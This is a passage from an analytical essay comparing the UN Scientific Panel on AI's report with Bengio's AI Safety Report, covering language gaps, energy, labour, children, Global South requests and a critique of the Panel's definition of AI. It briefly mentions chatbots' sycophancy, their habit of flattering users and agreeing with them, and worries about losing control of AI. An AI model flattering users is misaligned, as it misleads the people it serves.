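The reports sometimes use similar facts for different purposes. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI models answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday American culture correctly, and 12 per cent of those about Ethiopian culture. They list this with other limits on AI's abilities, such as its trouble with household robots. The Panel treats language as a question of fairness and safety, and reports that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text. It also reports that machine translation into or from Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

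This affects what an official would do. Someone who reads about a limit on a model's ability may wait for a better model, while someone who reads about insecticides would want a developer or regulator to test the system in Tigrinya before a clinic uses it.

The pattern is similar for energy. The Safety Report discusses it as a possible constraint on progress and estimates that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power. The Panel discusses emissions, water use, electronic waste and the mining of critical minerals, and adds that the harm falls disproportionately on the Global South. But it lists the environment among the subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, because there is no agreed way to measure AI's footprint.

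On labour, both reports rely on studies from the United States and Denmark. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on whether there will be enough work. Their one paragraph on inequality includes an estimate that AI could raise growth in rich countries more than twice as much as in poor ones. The Panel asks who will receive the gains from AI, and what will happen to countries that depend on taxing wages if income moves to the owners of AI companies.

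The difference is clearest for children. The Safety Report covers sexual images of minors and pupils who use apps to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. The Panel also covers abuse and includes an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 Global South countries have had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes. It adds AI toys, companion chatbots and children's rights to information and education.

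### What one Southern adviser asked for

A second test is to compare the Panel's report with what people in the South had asked of it. In April 2026, *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026) set out three priorities: AI's effects on economies and societies, access to AI and a share in its benefits, and the fragmentation of AI governance. The author works for the South Centre, the developing countries' research organisation, which published the paper with a note that the views are the author's own. The paper is therefore an informed proposal, not a formal request from any government.

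Under those three headings the paper makes more specific requests. These are the main ones:

| Request | What the Panel did | Sections |
|---|---|---|
| Assess access to AI systems and infrastructure | Made it a main finding | 2.2 to 2.4 |
| Give guidance on skills and capacity-building | Discussed training, AI literacy and institutions | 2.4, 2.5 |
| Identify who gains and who bears the costs | Called distribution the unresolved core question | 2.3, 3.3 |
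| Show effects by country, not only global totals | Gave a few national cases | 2.3, 3.3 |
| Analyse the financing of data centres and other infrastructure | Named the proposed Global Fund, without analysis | 2.4 |
| Map governance forums and whether they represent the South's priorities | Listed forums, but not whose priorities prevail in them | 3.7 |
| Estimate the value that companies extract from Southern data | No estimate | None |
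| Review existing schemes for sharing AI's benefits | No review | None |

All three priorities appear in the July report. The Panel dealt with two of the eight requests at some length, four in part and two not at all.

The matches are weak evidence of the paper's influence. The Group of 77 had been raising access and capacity-building since early 2025, and the resolution that created the Panel mentions both, so members would have covered them without reading anything by Danish. The request to put a value on Southern data is more distinctive, and an estimate in the July report would have been better evidence of uptake. The report has no such estimate, but it came out only eleven weeks after the paper.

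The Panel's rules also explain some of the gaps. It may only assess existing research, so it can't assess what a Kenyan's or an Indonesian's data is worth to an AI company if nobody has worked that out. The ban on prescribing policies makes it awkward to propose new ways of sharing benefits, though members came close to recommendations elsewhere, for example when they wrote that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems.

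### Why membership can't take all the credit

Half the Panel's members come from the Global South, and they may well have pressed for it to write about languages and computing power. But the two reports differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show that this is why it did.

The division of labour was partly deliberate. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of their 2026 edition to complement other work, and named the Panel as an example of that work. Their 2025 edition had covered bias, the environment, privacy and copyright, so the absence of the environment from the 2026 edition doesn't show that a mostly Northern team had overlooked it. The mostly Northern experts in the Delphi study also gave environmental harm and inequality a high chance of causing catastrophe.

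The General Assembly asked for opportunities and impacts as well as risks, so the Panel would have had to write about health care and development whatever countries its members came from. UN staff also helped with the work. Three of the nine rapporteurs came from UNESCO and two from the UN human rights office, which may partly explain the attention to human rights, though the Panel had full control over the content.

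The reports' dates matter because AI advanced quickly between them. The Safety Report used evidence published before December 2025 and gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of about 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, while the best score the Panel reported was 88 per cent. A group writing in the summer of 2026 had better reason to worry about losing control of AI, wherever its members came from. Length matters too, since the Panel covered more subjects in a quarter of the space and could give few of them the detail that the Safety Report gives to cyberattacks.

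Members' fields of research may matter as much as their nationalities. The Panel's estimate that over 1,000 languages already have the foundations for inclusion in AI comes from a 2026 paper co-written by Anna Korhonen, the Panel's Finnish member. Tuka Alhanai, the member from the United Arab Emirates, led a study of African languages that the Panel cites. Sonia Livingstone, a British member, is best known for her research on children and digital media. But a search that covers every region is more likely to find researchers on these subjects than one that focuses on the leading AI laboratories.

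A cleaner test would need two panels with the same mandate, deadline and report length but different members. If that isn't possible, researchers could compare the Panel's successive drafts and record which members proposed each finding.

The comparison does show that a group with a broad membership can still include severe risks. Members from 37 countries agreed on a text that warns of possible "catastrophic outcomes". Bengio's presence may have helped, but he wasn't the only one to warn of severe risks. When the United Nations (2026) released the report, he stressed that science can't rule out catastrophic harm from AI. Ressa also called the risks too high, listing those "to societies, to security, and to our species", and added that the forces behind AI would not deliver its benefits. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, spoke mainly about unequal benefits, and all three could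 cite the report in support of their concerns.

### Southern authors and Northern evidence

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI acknowledges that the evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings, and that economic studies focus more on rich countries, large firms and formal jobs. Changing the Panel's membership can't solve this problem. The Panel warns that policies based on such studies may not suit the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that little data exists on AI use by occupation outside the United States.

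So an economist from Dakar who reviews the research on AI and jobs will mostly read about Americans and Danes. She may ask better questions about it than an economist from Boston would, and notice that nobody has studied street traders, but she can't estimate the effect on them. All scientific assessments that only review existing work have this limit. Citizens' panels and regional workshops can at least record what people expect or fear before researchers have measured it.

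The Panel used studies from the South where they exist, and many are about benefits. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and health workers in Rwanda responded well to a system that translates to and from Kinyarwanda. There is less evidence on harm, apart from the deepfakes of children and the mistranslations. This may be partly because organisations running AI projects have a reason to study whether they work, while fewer people have the money to study who they hurt.

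The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain funded the Panel itself, along with the Omidyar Network Fund, which was founded with an American technology fortune. Nothing in the report suggests that these funders influenced it. But donors from the Global South could have helped the Panel commission the missing studies, if it had been allowed to do so.

### Whether the definition of AI hides its makers

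The Panel's report has also been criticised for its definition of AI. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects to the phrase "perceive, learn and act" and compares the definition with earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and are "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU's AI Act restored only "designed to operate". The Panel's definition mentions neither objectives nor design.

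Salvaggio argues that governments will use the report as a reference and so adopt a view of AI in which nobody is responsible for what it does. He links this to Bengio's concern with extreme risks, which he thinks draws attention to what a system can do and away from the people who built it that way.

He is right about the wording, and the problem goes beyond the definition. The Panel writes that "AI chatbots have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. It would have been more accurate to say that companies trained the chatbots on human ratings that rewarded agreement.

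Elsewhere, though, the Panel is clear about who makes the decisions. Salvaggio himself quotes a passage in which it calls design and deployment decisions the main drivers of harm. The Panel also states that private firms decide on training data and safeguards, that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and that liability rules must cover AI agents. These findings would be more useful to a regulator than a definition.

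The link with Bengio is weaker. If his views had shaped the definition, the same omission should appear in the Safety Report, which he chaired alone. But that report describes what developers do at each stage of building general-purpose AI. The definition more likely came from a committee of 40 people who wanted a short description that would cover every kind of AI.

A law can still cover AI's designers even if its definition of AI leaves them out. The AI Act also omits "human-defined", but its duties fall mostly on companies because it defines them separately. Salvaggio's concern is more serious for countries that have no such law and may copy the UN's wording into their first one. The Panel could put the makers back into the definition by adding one clause in its 2027 report.
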